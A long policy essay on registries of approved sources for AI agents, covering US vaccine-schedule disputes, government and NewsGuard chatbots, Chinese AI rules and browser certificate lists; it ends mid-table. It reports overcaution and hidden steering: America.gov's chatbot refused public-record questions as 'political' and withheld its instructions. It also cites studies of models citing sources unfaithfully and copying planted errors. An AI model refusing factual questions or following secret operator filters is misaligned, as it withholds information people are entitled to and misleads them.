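The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that has advised the CDC since 1964. Its decisions reach patients in five steps, which Coyle (2026), in *Importance of Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, sets out for the American Immunization Registry Association (AIRA):

1. ACIP reviews the evidence and votes on a recommendation.
2. If the CDC's director accepts it, the CDC adds it to the immunisation schedule.
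3. A CDC project called Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi) translates it into technical rules.
4. Developers program the rules into clinics' patient-record systems and into state immunisation registries, which gather a child's records from different clinics.
5. The software compares each patient's record with the rules and tells the clinician which dose is due.

The third step exists because ACIP published its recommendations only in clinical language, which each system's developers had to interpret themselves. According to the CDC's *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)*, the results often varied and did not always match what medical experts expected. Two clinics could get different answers about the same child from software based on the same text.

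CDSi gives developers a 151-page logic specification, tables of the ages and intervals for each vaccine, and test cases, which are example patients with known correct answers. For instance, a child should get the first routine dose of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine no earlier than 12 months of age, though a dose up to four days early still counts. If a record shows a dose at 11 months, the software should not count it and should recommend another. Developers can run a case like this to check that their software does so.

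Nearly every state runs an immunisation registry, and about 95% of children under six have records in one, according to recent CDC surveys. Some of these registries may adapt the CDC's rules. ACIP's decisions also have legal effects. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends, and since 1993 it has decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme provides free to families who might otherwise go without.

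A correct vaccine recommendation can still be mistranslated into a software rule. The release notes on AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support* page list "numerous" corrections and improvements in the CDC's August 2026 tables, including some for whooping cough and chickenpox. A registry for AI agents would need test cases too, because an agent that follows a mistranslated entry exactly can still do the wrong thing.

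### The new committee

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. His changes to vaccine policy led to a lawsuit, and the federal judge in the case described them in detail in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). On 27 May 2025, Kennedy told the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. He did not consult ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later he announced the first replacements.

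The new committee voted in June for flu vaccines without thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccines from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making". Lee (2025) reports in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* that the committee also recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV). In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to give hepatitis B vaccine to babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus.

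Moving a vaccine from routine to shared decision-making may affect software more than it affects doctors. Doctors give a routine vaccine by default unless there is a medical reason not to. Under shared decision-making there is no default, and the doctor and family decide case by case. A doctor can raise the subject either way, but a program that sends reminders only for routine vaccines would stop sending them for this one.

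### The autism page

On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had previously stated that studies showed no link. It now stated that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency kept the old heading, with an asterisk, under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

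No study can rule out every effect, however small. A 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children by Anders Hviid and colleagues found that those who had received the MMR vaccine were slightly less likely to be diagnosed with autism. The margin of error ran from 15% less likely to 2% more likely, so any harmful effect across the whole group would have to be very small. Large studies of thimerosal and of aluminium, which is added to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response, have also found no link. A registry that required researchers to exclude all possible harm before it accepted a claim of safety would have to reject nearly all such claims, including those about ordinary foods.

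The new wording did not affect the CDSi rules, which come from the schedule. But a registry that listed the CDC as a credible source on vaccines would have accepted the page before and after the change, since both versions came from the CDC. Demetre Daskalakis, who led the agency's immunisation centre until August 2025, now advises doctors to check the CDC's website against other sources, according to the IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), but an agent that may consult only one source can't do that.

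### From 17 diseases to 11

In December 2025 President Trump asked the health department to compare the US schedule with those of other rich countries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Begins Process to Align U.S. Core Childhood Vaccine* (2025) describes the order as following international best practice. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of diseases covered by the routine childhood schedule from 17 to 11. He acted on advice from the heads of three other health agencies, and ACIP did not vote. Vaccines against rotavirus, flu, hepatitis A and B, meningococcal disease and COVID-19 moved to shared decision-making, and some were also recommended for high-risk groups.

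The administration argued that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education, without mandates. The comparison is a fair reason to review the schedule, but it doesn't show that the shorter list suits American children, because countries differ in disease rates and health services. Denmark, for example, can limit the hepatitis B vaccine to babies at higher risk partly because it tests nearly all pregnant women for the virus.

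The January schedule seems never to have reached the CDC's published software rules. Version 4.64 of the data tables came out in November 2025, and the next version, 4.65, came out in August 2026, after a court had suspended the January schedule. If the judge was right about the schedule, the slow updates protected patients here, although slow updates did a lot of harm in the case of beta-blockers.

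An agent that checked the CDC's schedule before every decision would have switched to the shorter list on 5 January and back 70 days later. In that time, about 690,000 American babies reach two months, when the first dose of rotavirus vaccine is due. Many would still have had the vaccine because a doctor or parent raised it. But babies must start it before they are 15 weeks old, so some who missed it could not have caught up.

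The delay also kept the flu and MMRV changes in the tables until August, about five months after the court suspended the votes behind them. A registry could announce large changes some weeks before they take effect but let its keeper withdraw an entry at once.

### The court order and the stalled committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that they were likely to show that the new committee broke a law requiring federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced, and that the CDC should not have bypassed ACIP in January. He suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all the new committee's votes until the case is decided.

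The old schedule therefore came back, but nobody could update it. In June government lawyers asked for a faster appeal, complaining that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) said that no new vaccine against flu, COVID-19 or respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) could be added while ACIP could not act. Three months later, Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the Food and Drug Administration had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stopped.

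A measles outbreak made the gap more serious. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a conference in the autumn that ACIP could not consider broadening its advice on giving infants an extra, early measles dose. A list of approved claims can be expected to wrongly exclude advice like this when the body that maintains it can't act.

The two sides disagree about who caused the stoppage. The administration says any new members would probably need the court's approval. Murphy, however, had refused to forbid ACIP from meeting or to choose its members himself, saying that forming a balanced committee was the health department's job. The department could have started recruiting members in March, though recruitment took about two years under the old procedure. It is now taking nominations until 31 December 2026. In June it adopted a new charter that, according to Walensky, narrows ACIP's role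 in recommending vaccines and emphasizes other ways of preventing disease more than before.

Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that ACIP had cancelled two meetings by the time an appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October. The administration challenged only the block on the 13 appointees, so a victory would let them return but would not in itself restore the January schedule or the earlier votes. Chief Judge David Barron said that the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, listed no decision as of 23 October, and none seems to have been reported since.

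### The President's list

President Trump issued an executive order on 29 May 2026 without waiting for the appeal. The order, the White House's *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations With Best Practices From Peer*, told the CDC and ACIP to review the health department's comparison with other countries and update the schedule as far as the law allowed. Healthcare Purchasing News' *President Trump Issues Executive Order to Update U.S. Childhood Vaccine Schedule* called the order largely symbolic for now because ACIP could not meet.

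On 10 August he issued a list himself. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) names the same 11 diseases as the January schedule and blames the litigation for the delay. It tells federal agencies to advance the list as far as the law allows and advises states to consider changing their school requirements. The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy (AMCP, 2026) criticized the move as "executive fiat" in place of a slower but more legally sound process.

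An agent that looked up the official US vaccine schedule would now find two, the CDC schedule that the court restored and the President's. The May order directs agencies to follow the schedule that ACIP recommends and the CDC adopts, while the August order directs them to promote a list that ACIP never voted on. If a registry named "the federal government" as its authority on vaccines, that would not determine which schedule an agent should use. The registry would have to name the body that decides and the legal procedure it uses, so that an announcement from anyone else, even the President, wouldn't count as an entry.

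Some of the August list would also be hard to turn into rules. It says children should receive separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella once these are available in the United States, and should have every vaccination at a separate visit "to the maximum extent feasible". Software that applied the first part too early would cancel the combined vaccine and recommend three separate ones that aren't available.

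### Rival rules for the same software

The AAP published its own schedule on 19 August 2025. Kennedy responded the same day, calling it "corporate-friendly" and warning doctors and hospitals that recommendations that differed from the CDC's were not protected from liability under the federal vaccine injury law. Whether or not he was right about the law, the threat shows how the official keeper of a list can make people afraid to use a competing version.

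After the May order, Healthcare Purchasing News reported that at least 23 states and Washington, D.C. still planned to follow the existing recommendations. But each developer would again have to turn the clinical text of an AAP schedule into code, a problem CDSi had solved. Coyle warned in March 2026 that programming every variation was expensive and that some systems could not run more than one schedule.

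AIRA therefore began publishing data tables based on the advice of the AAP and three other medical societies. It puts them beside the CDC's tables and lets states and health systems choose. The tables work with the CDC's existing logic specification, so developers don't need a new program. AIRA could fork the content of the list with fairly little work because the CDC had kept the ages and intervals separate from the logic and published both.

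The fork is incomplete, though. AIRA's September 2026 release covers only this season's flu, COVID-19 and RSV recommendations, and has no test cases yet. Speaking at the same conference as Walensky, Jason Goldman of the American College of Physicians called the societies' advice "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said they lacked the resources to replace a working ACIP.

### One child in two systems

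Suppose a healthy girl turned seven months old on 1 October 2026. Her mother tested negative for hepatitis B. The girl has had all her doses against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio, Hib (a cause of meningitis) and pneumococcal disease, but no other vaccines. One clinic's software follows the AAP schedule and another's follows the President's list.

| Vaccine | Clinic using the AAP schedule | Clinic using the President's list |
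|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Overdue since birth | For her parents and doctor to decide |
| Rotavirus | Missed, and she is now too old to start | Was for her parents and doctor to decide |
| Flu | Due this season | For her parents and doctor to decide |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Due at 12 months | Due at 12 months |
| Overall | Behind | Up to date |

Neither program has made a mistake. If she moves from the second clinic to the first, she goes from up to date to behind, even though her vaccinations haven't changed. Likewise, a county that changed schedules could report a sudden rise in the share of children who are up to date when no child had received an extra dose.

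The CDC's August tables would match the AAP's recommendations for hepatitis B and rotavirus, because the court's order restored the earlier rules. The differences are in the seasonal vaccines. The CDC kept its 2025–26 recommendations for flu, COVID-19 and RSV so that software could evaluate doses already given, while AIRA's tables have recommendations for 2026–27.

An agent that sends reminders or orders vaccines should therefore record which schedule and version it used, never just "up to date". The CDC's August tables now label each forecast as routine, high-risk or shared decision-making, and the agent also needs a rule for the last group. For these vaccines, a sensible agent would ask the doctor to discuss the dose with the parents rather than book it or drop the subject. That takes doctors' time, and the judge accepted that doctors were doing such work without pay.

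### Who captured the committee?

Each side says the other captured ACIP. Critics of the new leadership point to how it chose the members. Recruitment had traditionally involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and checks for conflicts of interest. Murphy found that Kennedy's process took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. Only six of the 15 members at the time of the ruling appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and that count included two recent appointees whom Murphy assumed to be qualified without checking.

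The government answered that the members all had advanced degrees and came from a range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, such as psychiatry or heart disease in children. But under ACIP's charter, members should have knowledge of vaccines or immunisation, and the government offered little evidence of this beyond the short biographies on ACIP's website. Murphy's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence might show more relevant experience.

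The stronger evidence of political control is that the administration changed the schedule without ACIP in May 2025 and January 2026. By the second change, Kennedy had appointed every member, so the administration was bypassing even its own committee. Capture also requires that the controlling group act for its own ends, and the evidence for that is less clear. The government's lawyer told the court that the government wanted more children to receive the core vaccines, such as the one for measles. Murphy did not rule on whether the new committee was under undue influence, because its lack of balance was enough to decide the point.

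Kennedy accused the old committee of being too close to industry. When he dismissed it, he cited a congressional investigation from 2000 into RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine withdrawn because it sometimes caused a dangerous bowel obstruction. Four of the eight members who had voted on guidelines for it had financial ties to companies developing rival rotavirus vaccines. He also cited a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, which found omissions in 97% of the disclosure forms it examined. That report covered the CDC's advisory committees in general, and an incomplete form does not necessarily mean that a member had a conflict of interest.

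These were real failings, but the evidence is old. In 2025 Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Most of the recent conflicts involved research funding, and few involved personal income from vaccine makers. Members may have left some conflicts undeclared, as the inspector general's report suggests, though the federal database of payments to doctors makes such omissions easier to catch.

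On a panel of 17, 5% is about one person. Kennedy could have dismissed that member or barred them from certain votes, so industry ties don't explain why he removed everyone. Questions about outside money continued with his replacements. Reuters reported in June 2025 that two of the first eight, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck.

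The evidence for political control of ACIP since 2025 is much stronger than the evidence for industry control just before then. ACIP's members served overlapping four-year terms, which would normally prevent one health secretary from choosing the whole panel, but the terms gave no protection once the secretary could end them all on the same day. A claim registry with a similar panel would need a rule that members can be dismissed only for a stated cause, and that someone other than the person who appoints them decides whether the cause is sufficient.

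## Chatbots limited to approved sources

Some chatbots may search only sources that a keeper has approved. They are the closest thing in wide use to a registry of sources, though most only answer questions. The US government's America.gov draws on about 29,000 official websites, and NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, has a chatbot limited to those it has rated. China's government decides which outlets other websites may take news from, and sets standards for the text companies use to train public chatbots.

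### From the list to the answer

These chatbots usually work by *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant text and a language model writes from it:

1. Software copies the listed sites, cuts their pages into short passages and builds an index.
2. When someone asks a question, the software picks the passages closest to it in meaning. Nothing outside the index can turn up.
3. The model receives the question, the passages and the operator's hidden instructions, called a system prompt. It writes an answer with links.
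4. Filters check the draft. One may block subjects that the operator wants to avoid, and another may compare each sentence with the passage it cites.

The list limits which sources the chatbot searches, but the model also draws on its training data, which came mostly from sites that nobody approved. If the passages it finds don't fully answer the question, the model may supply the rest from its training and cite whichever approved page looks closest. In a 2024 experiment, Jonas Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of a model's citations may have pointed to documents that had not shaped the answer.

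Models can also adopt errors from their sources. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models documents in which they had altered facts such as drug doses. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, though less often when the altered figure was very far from the correct one. An operator who makes a model follow its sources more strictly will therefore get fewer fabrications but more errors copied from the sources. When the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, any chatbot that relied on the agency's site would have had to repeat the new version.

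A chatbot limited to accurate sources can still give a wrong answer. Suppose a 66-year-old American asks whether she can put off joining Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, because she has cover through her employer. According to one official page, people with cover from a current job can wait without a penalty. According to another, COBRA, which lets people keep an employer's plan after they leave the job, doesn't count. If she is on COBRA and the chatbot retrieves only the first page, it will tell her she can wait and link to a correct government page, and she may pay higher premiums for the rest of her life.

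Legal research tools often make errors even when they search good sources. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search curated collections of cases and statutes. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that didn't support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without access to such a collection did so 43% of the time. Today's models are better, but small error rates add up over a long answer. If each sentence had a 3% chance of not matching its source (an invented figure), about one in five eight-sentence answers would contain a mismatch.

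Britain released a similar chatbot more than four months before the United States did. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat in May to answer questions using 80,000 pages of guidance (GDS, 2026). In its first pilot, reported in January 2024, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but GDS judged them less accurate than people expect from a government site.

### America.gov's first two days

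President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and the General Services Administration, which manages property and technology for federal agencies, runs it. The site uses two models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's company. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's promise that "every answer comes from official government websites with links to the original sources".

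Some of those answers contradicted the President, according to *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. One answer to reporters stated that official sources did not show widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. Others attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and noted that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. An answer about the Pentagon used the name Department of Defense, although Trump had ordered a change to Department of War in 2025.

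The chatbot began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked about the election again, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The answers are matters of public record, and the National Archives publishes the election result that the chatbot withheld on its website.

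The change was partial and inconsistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to say who had won when Lotz asked at about 9:15 the next morning. It also refused to tell an editor in New Jersey, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again, including that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report, adds that on the same day the chatbot still cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

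### Who changed the answers

Nobody outside the project has established this. Fortune's headline for Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) credited the White House with the change, while the AFP report called the cause unclear. The White House responded to questions by saying the site would "continue to be updated", and the GSA did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions. The chatbot told Lotz that it could not share its internal instructions.

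There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that a question about an election may be so close to a model's limit on political topics that chance decides the answer. That limit may also differ between Gemini and Grok. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so it could still show old ones after a change. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation foundation, accepted that chance might be the cause but said the restrictions could also be steering answers towards what the President or his party wants.

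Chance explains the mixed answers on the second day better than it explains the start of the refusals. Reporters first got direct answers and then, in the time it takes to give a speech, began getting stock refusals on several subjects embarrassing to the President. That looks like a new instruction or filter. The site's published policy already ruled out campaign and party information, and a nervous engineer could have applied it too broadly, so the change need not have been an order to protect him. The chatbot still answered about inflation, which fits a crude filter for elections and scandals better than a careful effort to avoid contradicting him.

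As far as outsiders know, the list of 29,000 sources stayed the same throughout. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can therefore change what it tells people without changing the list. Similarly, an AI agent's operator could keep a secret list of subjects to avoid, and users would not know about it even if the keeper of a claim registry published every entry.

### Forms and renewals in 2027

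America.gov can currently explain how to claim a pension but can't file the claim. Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that from 2027 people should be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there, such as those for Medicare enrolment and passports. It would then be close to an AI agent, depending on how much it does without asking.

According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), Trump's executive order gives the White House budget office 90 days, until late December, to tell agencies how to connect. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but not tax filing, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. People will sign in through Login.gov, the government's identity service.

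A sign-in shows who is applying but not whether the chatbot has understood the rules. The woman on COBRA would be worse off if a system quietly postponed her enrolment than if it gave her bad advice, which she might check. Refusals would also do more harm. Someone who can't get an answer about the 2020 election can look it up elsewhere in seconds, but a filter that wrongly blocked a benefit application as "political" or "legal advice" could cost the applicant a month's income.

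Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) notes that the order promises accurate, reliable and transparent AI and rules out a central system of records on Americans, but does not specify what logs the shared sign-in will leave. Some logs would be useful because an applicant appealing against a wrong decision would need to know which version of which page the system relied on and which instruction applied that day.

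### NewsGuard's nine criteria

Steven Brill, a journalist, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, founded NewsGuard in 2018. Its staff score each news site out of 100. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
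| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard calls sites that score 75 or more "generally credible" and advises caution below 60. The total score is more useful to a person choosing a newspaper than to an AI agent checking claims. A site that repeatedly published falsehoods but met every other criterion would score 78, and so still count as generally credible. Such sites are probably rare, because an outlet that keeps publishing falsehoods will usually also fail the criterion on gathering information responsibly. But an agent would do better to require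 a pass on the criterion about repeated falsehoods than to rely on the total.

The score also applies to a whole site. Consortium News, an American outlet critical of US foreign policy, sued NewsGuard in 2023, complaining that the company had flagged more than 20,000 articles and videos because it objected to six. A federal court dismissed the case in 2025. Readers who see a warning can still read an article and judge it, but a chatbot that excludes the site cannot use any of its articles.

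In 2026 NewsGuard released its own chatbot, which answers only from sources NewsGuard has rated. It also audits other companies' chatbots. In one audit, 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited partisan sites styled as local news. Political groups on both the left and the right have paid for such sites. By June 2024 NewsGuard had counted 1,265 of them, more than the number of daily newspapers remaining in the United States.

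NewsGuard has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells its ratings to AI companies and offers its own chatbot as a remedy for the problem it measured. The figure also counts citations rather than errors, and an answer that cites a partisan site for a candidate's age may be correct. The margin of error would be about 7.6 percentage points if the questions were a random sample of what voters ask, but NewsGuard chose them, and a different set could give a very different figure.

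In an earlier audit, published in March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false stories from a pro-Russian network called Pravda a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then ran their own test, in which only 5% of answers repeated such stories and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of those references came up on obscure subjects that reputable outlets had written little about. Both results can be true because NewsGuard had built its questions around the false stories. An approved list would have kept Pravda out in either test, but it would also leave the chatbot unable to answer questions on subjects that no listed source covers.

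### The charge of bias and the FTC

Conservatives have accused NewsGuard of political bias for years. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, calculated in 2021 that left-leaning outlets averaged 93 points and right-leaning outlets 66. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to every outlet, asks outlets for comment before it fails them, and has at times scored Fox News above the liberal channel MSNBC.

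As with PolitiFact's verdicts on Republicans and Democrats, a gap in average scores can't by itself show whether NewsGuard is biased. Hause Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites and found that NewsGuard's agreed closely with the others, though experts may share a political outlook. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that people who had used pro-Trump hashtags on Twitter shared more links to low-quality sites than people who had used pro-Biden ones. The difference remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites instead of experts, and even when only Republicans did. This suggests that a fair rater would also have given outlets on the right lower marks on average, though it doesn't show that any particular score is correct.

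The argument has since become a legal dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers and others had colluded to deprive certain outlets of revenue. Later that year it conditionally approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. One condition bars the merged company from steering clients' advertisements away from outlets based on politics or a third party's journalistic standards. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, had pressed for stronger wording.

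NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for opinions that the First Amendment protects. The FTC has a legitimate interest in preventing collusion, since a few ad agencies place much of the country's advertising and one shared blocklist could ruin an outlet. The condition also lets individual advertisers give their own instructions. But its wording covers much more than collusion, because it takes a large customer away from any company that judges journalism by published standards. Here an outlet with a poor rating turned to a regulator to weaken the private body that had rated it, which differs from Stigler's account of industries capturing their own regulators.

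### China's two kinds of list

China keeps a list of approved news sources. Under Article 15 of its 2017 rules on internet news services, a website that republishes news may take it only from central or provincial news organisations and others that the state designates. The website must name the source and may not distort the content. The rules cover reports and comment on politics, the economy, military and foreign affairs, and sudden events. In October 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a list of 1,358 permitted sources, nearly four times as many as in 2016. The new list dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for investigations. Caixin could still publish, but other sites could no longer republish its news.

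Chatbots fall under separate rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI, which have been in force since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires the services' output to uphold "core socialist values", and Article 7 requires lawful sources of training data and steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Under the measures, any special state rules on using AI for news also apply. The measures don't specify whether a chatbot's summary of an article counts as republishing it.

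A technical standard from February 2024, most of which became a national standard the next year, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. A company must sample each source of training text before collecting it, and reject the source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy" information. Those terms legally include harming the nation's honour as well as pornography and fraud. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions on China's political system and history. The training rule works as a negative list, since a source is acceptable unless it fails the sampling test.

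Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked chatbots from China and elsewhere 145 political questions for a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's and Meta's models. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

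That answer could be a deliberate evasion, or it could be what a model invents when its training text contains almost nothing about a person. Comparing models can't fully separate the effects of training data, later tuning and filters. But switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one made more difference than asking in English instead of Chinese, which suggests that censored Chinese-language text isn't the whole cause. Filters account for some of the censorship. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched it write answers on forbidden subjects and then erase them, while copies of the model running on other companies' computers sometimes answered in full.

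The news rules can also affect models whose makers never agreed to them. Hannah Waight and colleagues found text matching Chinese state media in a large public collection of training data. When they trained a model further on such text, its answers became more favourable to China's government. Commercial chatbots, including American ones, also described that government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Limiting retrieval to an approved list would not remove this influence from an American company's chatbot, because the influence enters during training.

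### Seeing, contesting and leaving the list

| Keeper | Seeing the list | Contesting it | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government (America.gov) | Answers link to their sources, but the instructions and filters are secret | Users can rate an answer, but there is no known appeal against a refusal | Use an agency's own website or another chatbot |
| NewsGuard | The criteria are public, but full access to ratings costs money | Outlets can respond before a failing score appears and can seek a new review | Customers can cancel, but an outlet can't stop NewsGuard from rating it |
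| Chinese government | The 2021 news list is public, but companies' keyword lists are not | Users can complain to the company or the authorities, but dropped outlets have no known public appeal | Hard inside China, easier for developers abroad |

Chinese users have few alternatives because Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities block foreign services that don't comply. Developers elsewhere can download some Chinese models and change them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored subjects. Perplexity forked the model, not the list of approved sources, and needed engineers and computing power that an ordinary user doesn't have.

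Americans lose little by ignoring America.gov while it only answers questions. That would change if the site began handling applications and agencies then closed their phone lines and stopped accepting paper forms, although the order's reported terms don't require agencies to do so. The operators could make refusals easier to contest by publishing each rule that excludes a subject, with the date it took effect. They would have good reason to keep some security filters secret, since attackers could study them, but attackers could not exploit a rule against discussing who won an election.

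## Alternatives to a single registry

Web browsers rely on lists of organisations that are allowed to vouch for the identity of websites. Like Bondar's proposed registry, these lists name approved sources, but Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft each maintain their own, and they sometimes disagree. Their experience gives some idea of how a system with several registries might work for the claims that AI agents act on.

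### How a browser decides to trust a site

Suppose a customer opens her bank's website. Her browser has to establish that it has reached the bank and not an impostor:

1. The site sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. An issuer, formally called a certificate authority, signs it after checking that the applicant controls the address.
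2. The browser follows the signatures back to an issuer on its list.
3. It checks that the address matches, that the certificate is in date and, as far as it can, that the issuer hasn't cancelled it.
4. Many browsers also require proof that the certificate appears in at least two public logs.

A browser checks a site's certificate against a list of trusted issuers and shows a warning if the check fails. But an issuer on the list can usually vouch for every address, so one compromised issuer can impersonate nearly any site (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, *Tracing Your Roots*, 2021). A claim registry could avoid this by limiting each source to a subject, so that agents would ignore an aviation regulator's signature on a drug recall.

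### Why there are several lists

In 2019, Mozilla explained why its Firefox browser uses its own list of trusted certificate issuers instead of the lists that come with Windows and other operating systems. The makers of those systems also serve governments and large companies, so their decisions may not suit individual users. With its own list, Mozilla can treat a site the same way on every computer and hold a public discussion before it adds an issuer. But Firefox may show errors when a company or an antivirus program adds a private issuer only to the operating system's list.

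The keepers share some of the work. According to their joint statement, the Common CA Database's *The View from Here* (2025), they pool information about issuers in one database and hold a six-week public discussion of each applicant, but each reaches its own decision. They say this collaboration prevents capture, but they are assessing themselves, and Google also runs an issuer, so it judges its competitors. Outsiders can, however, read the same audits and incident reports and object.

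The resulting lists differ a lot. *Certificate Root Stores*, by Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, counted 432 entries on Microsoft's list in 2022, of which 247 were on neither Apple's nor Mozilla's. On a narrower count, Ma and colleagues found 30 that only Microsoft had ever trusted for websites. Applications to add eleven of those to Mozilla's list had been rejected or abandoned.

The keepers of these lists also drop issuers at different speeds. In 2015 Google found forged certificates that traced back to CNNIC, a Chinese issuer. Apple dropped CNNIC within months but went on accepting 1,429 of its existing certificates. Mozilla stopped accepting new ones that year and removed the issuer in 2017, while Microsoft trusted it until 2020. Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from another issuer, Entrust, after November 2024, and Microsoft (2025) did so after 16 April 2025. Some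 other software copies Mozilla's list, and those copies have lagged by up to nearly two years.

When several organizations each decide which issuers to trust, a bad issuer rarely keeps everyone's trust for long, but some people stay exposed because of the software they use. The same would be true of hospitals whose agents followed different registries.

### Two removals

In 2011 an intruder took control of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer that also served the Dutch government, and made 531 false certificates. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that one for google.com turned up in connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Whoever used it could probably read the email of people at those addresses.

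Firmaprofesional, a Spanish issuer, broke a rule in Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) that certificates under a listed issuer must serve only websites, and not also email or timestamps, for example. It made no false certificates. In its account on Mozilla's public bug tracker (clopez, *Firmaprofesional*, 2026), the company admits that it twice confirmed it would comply and left three earlier messages from Google unanswered.

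| Stage | DigiNotar, 2011 | Firmaprofesional, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem begins | 10 July, first false certificate | 15 June, Google's rule takes effect |
| Issuer finds out | 19 July, in a routine check | 10 July, from Google |
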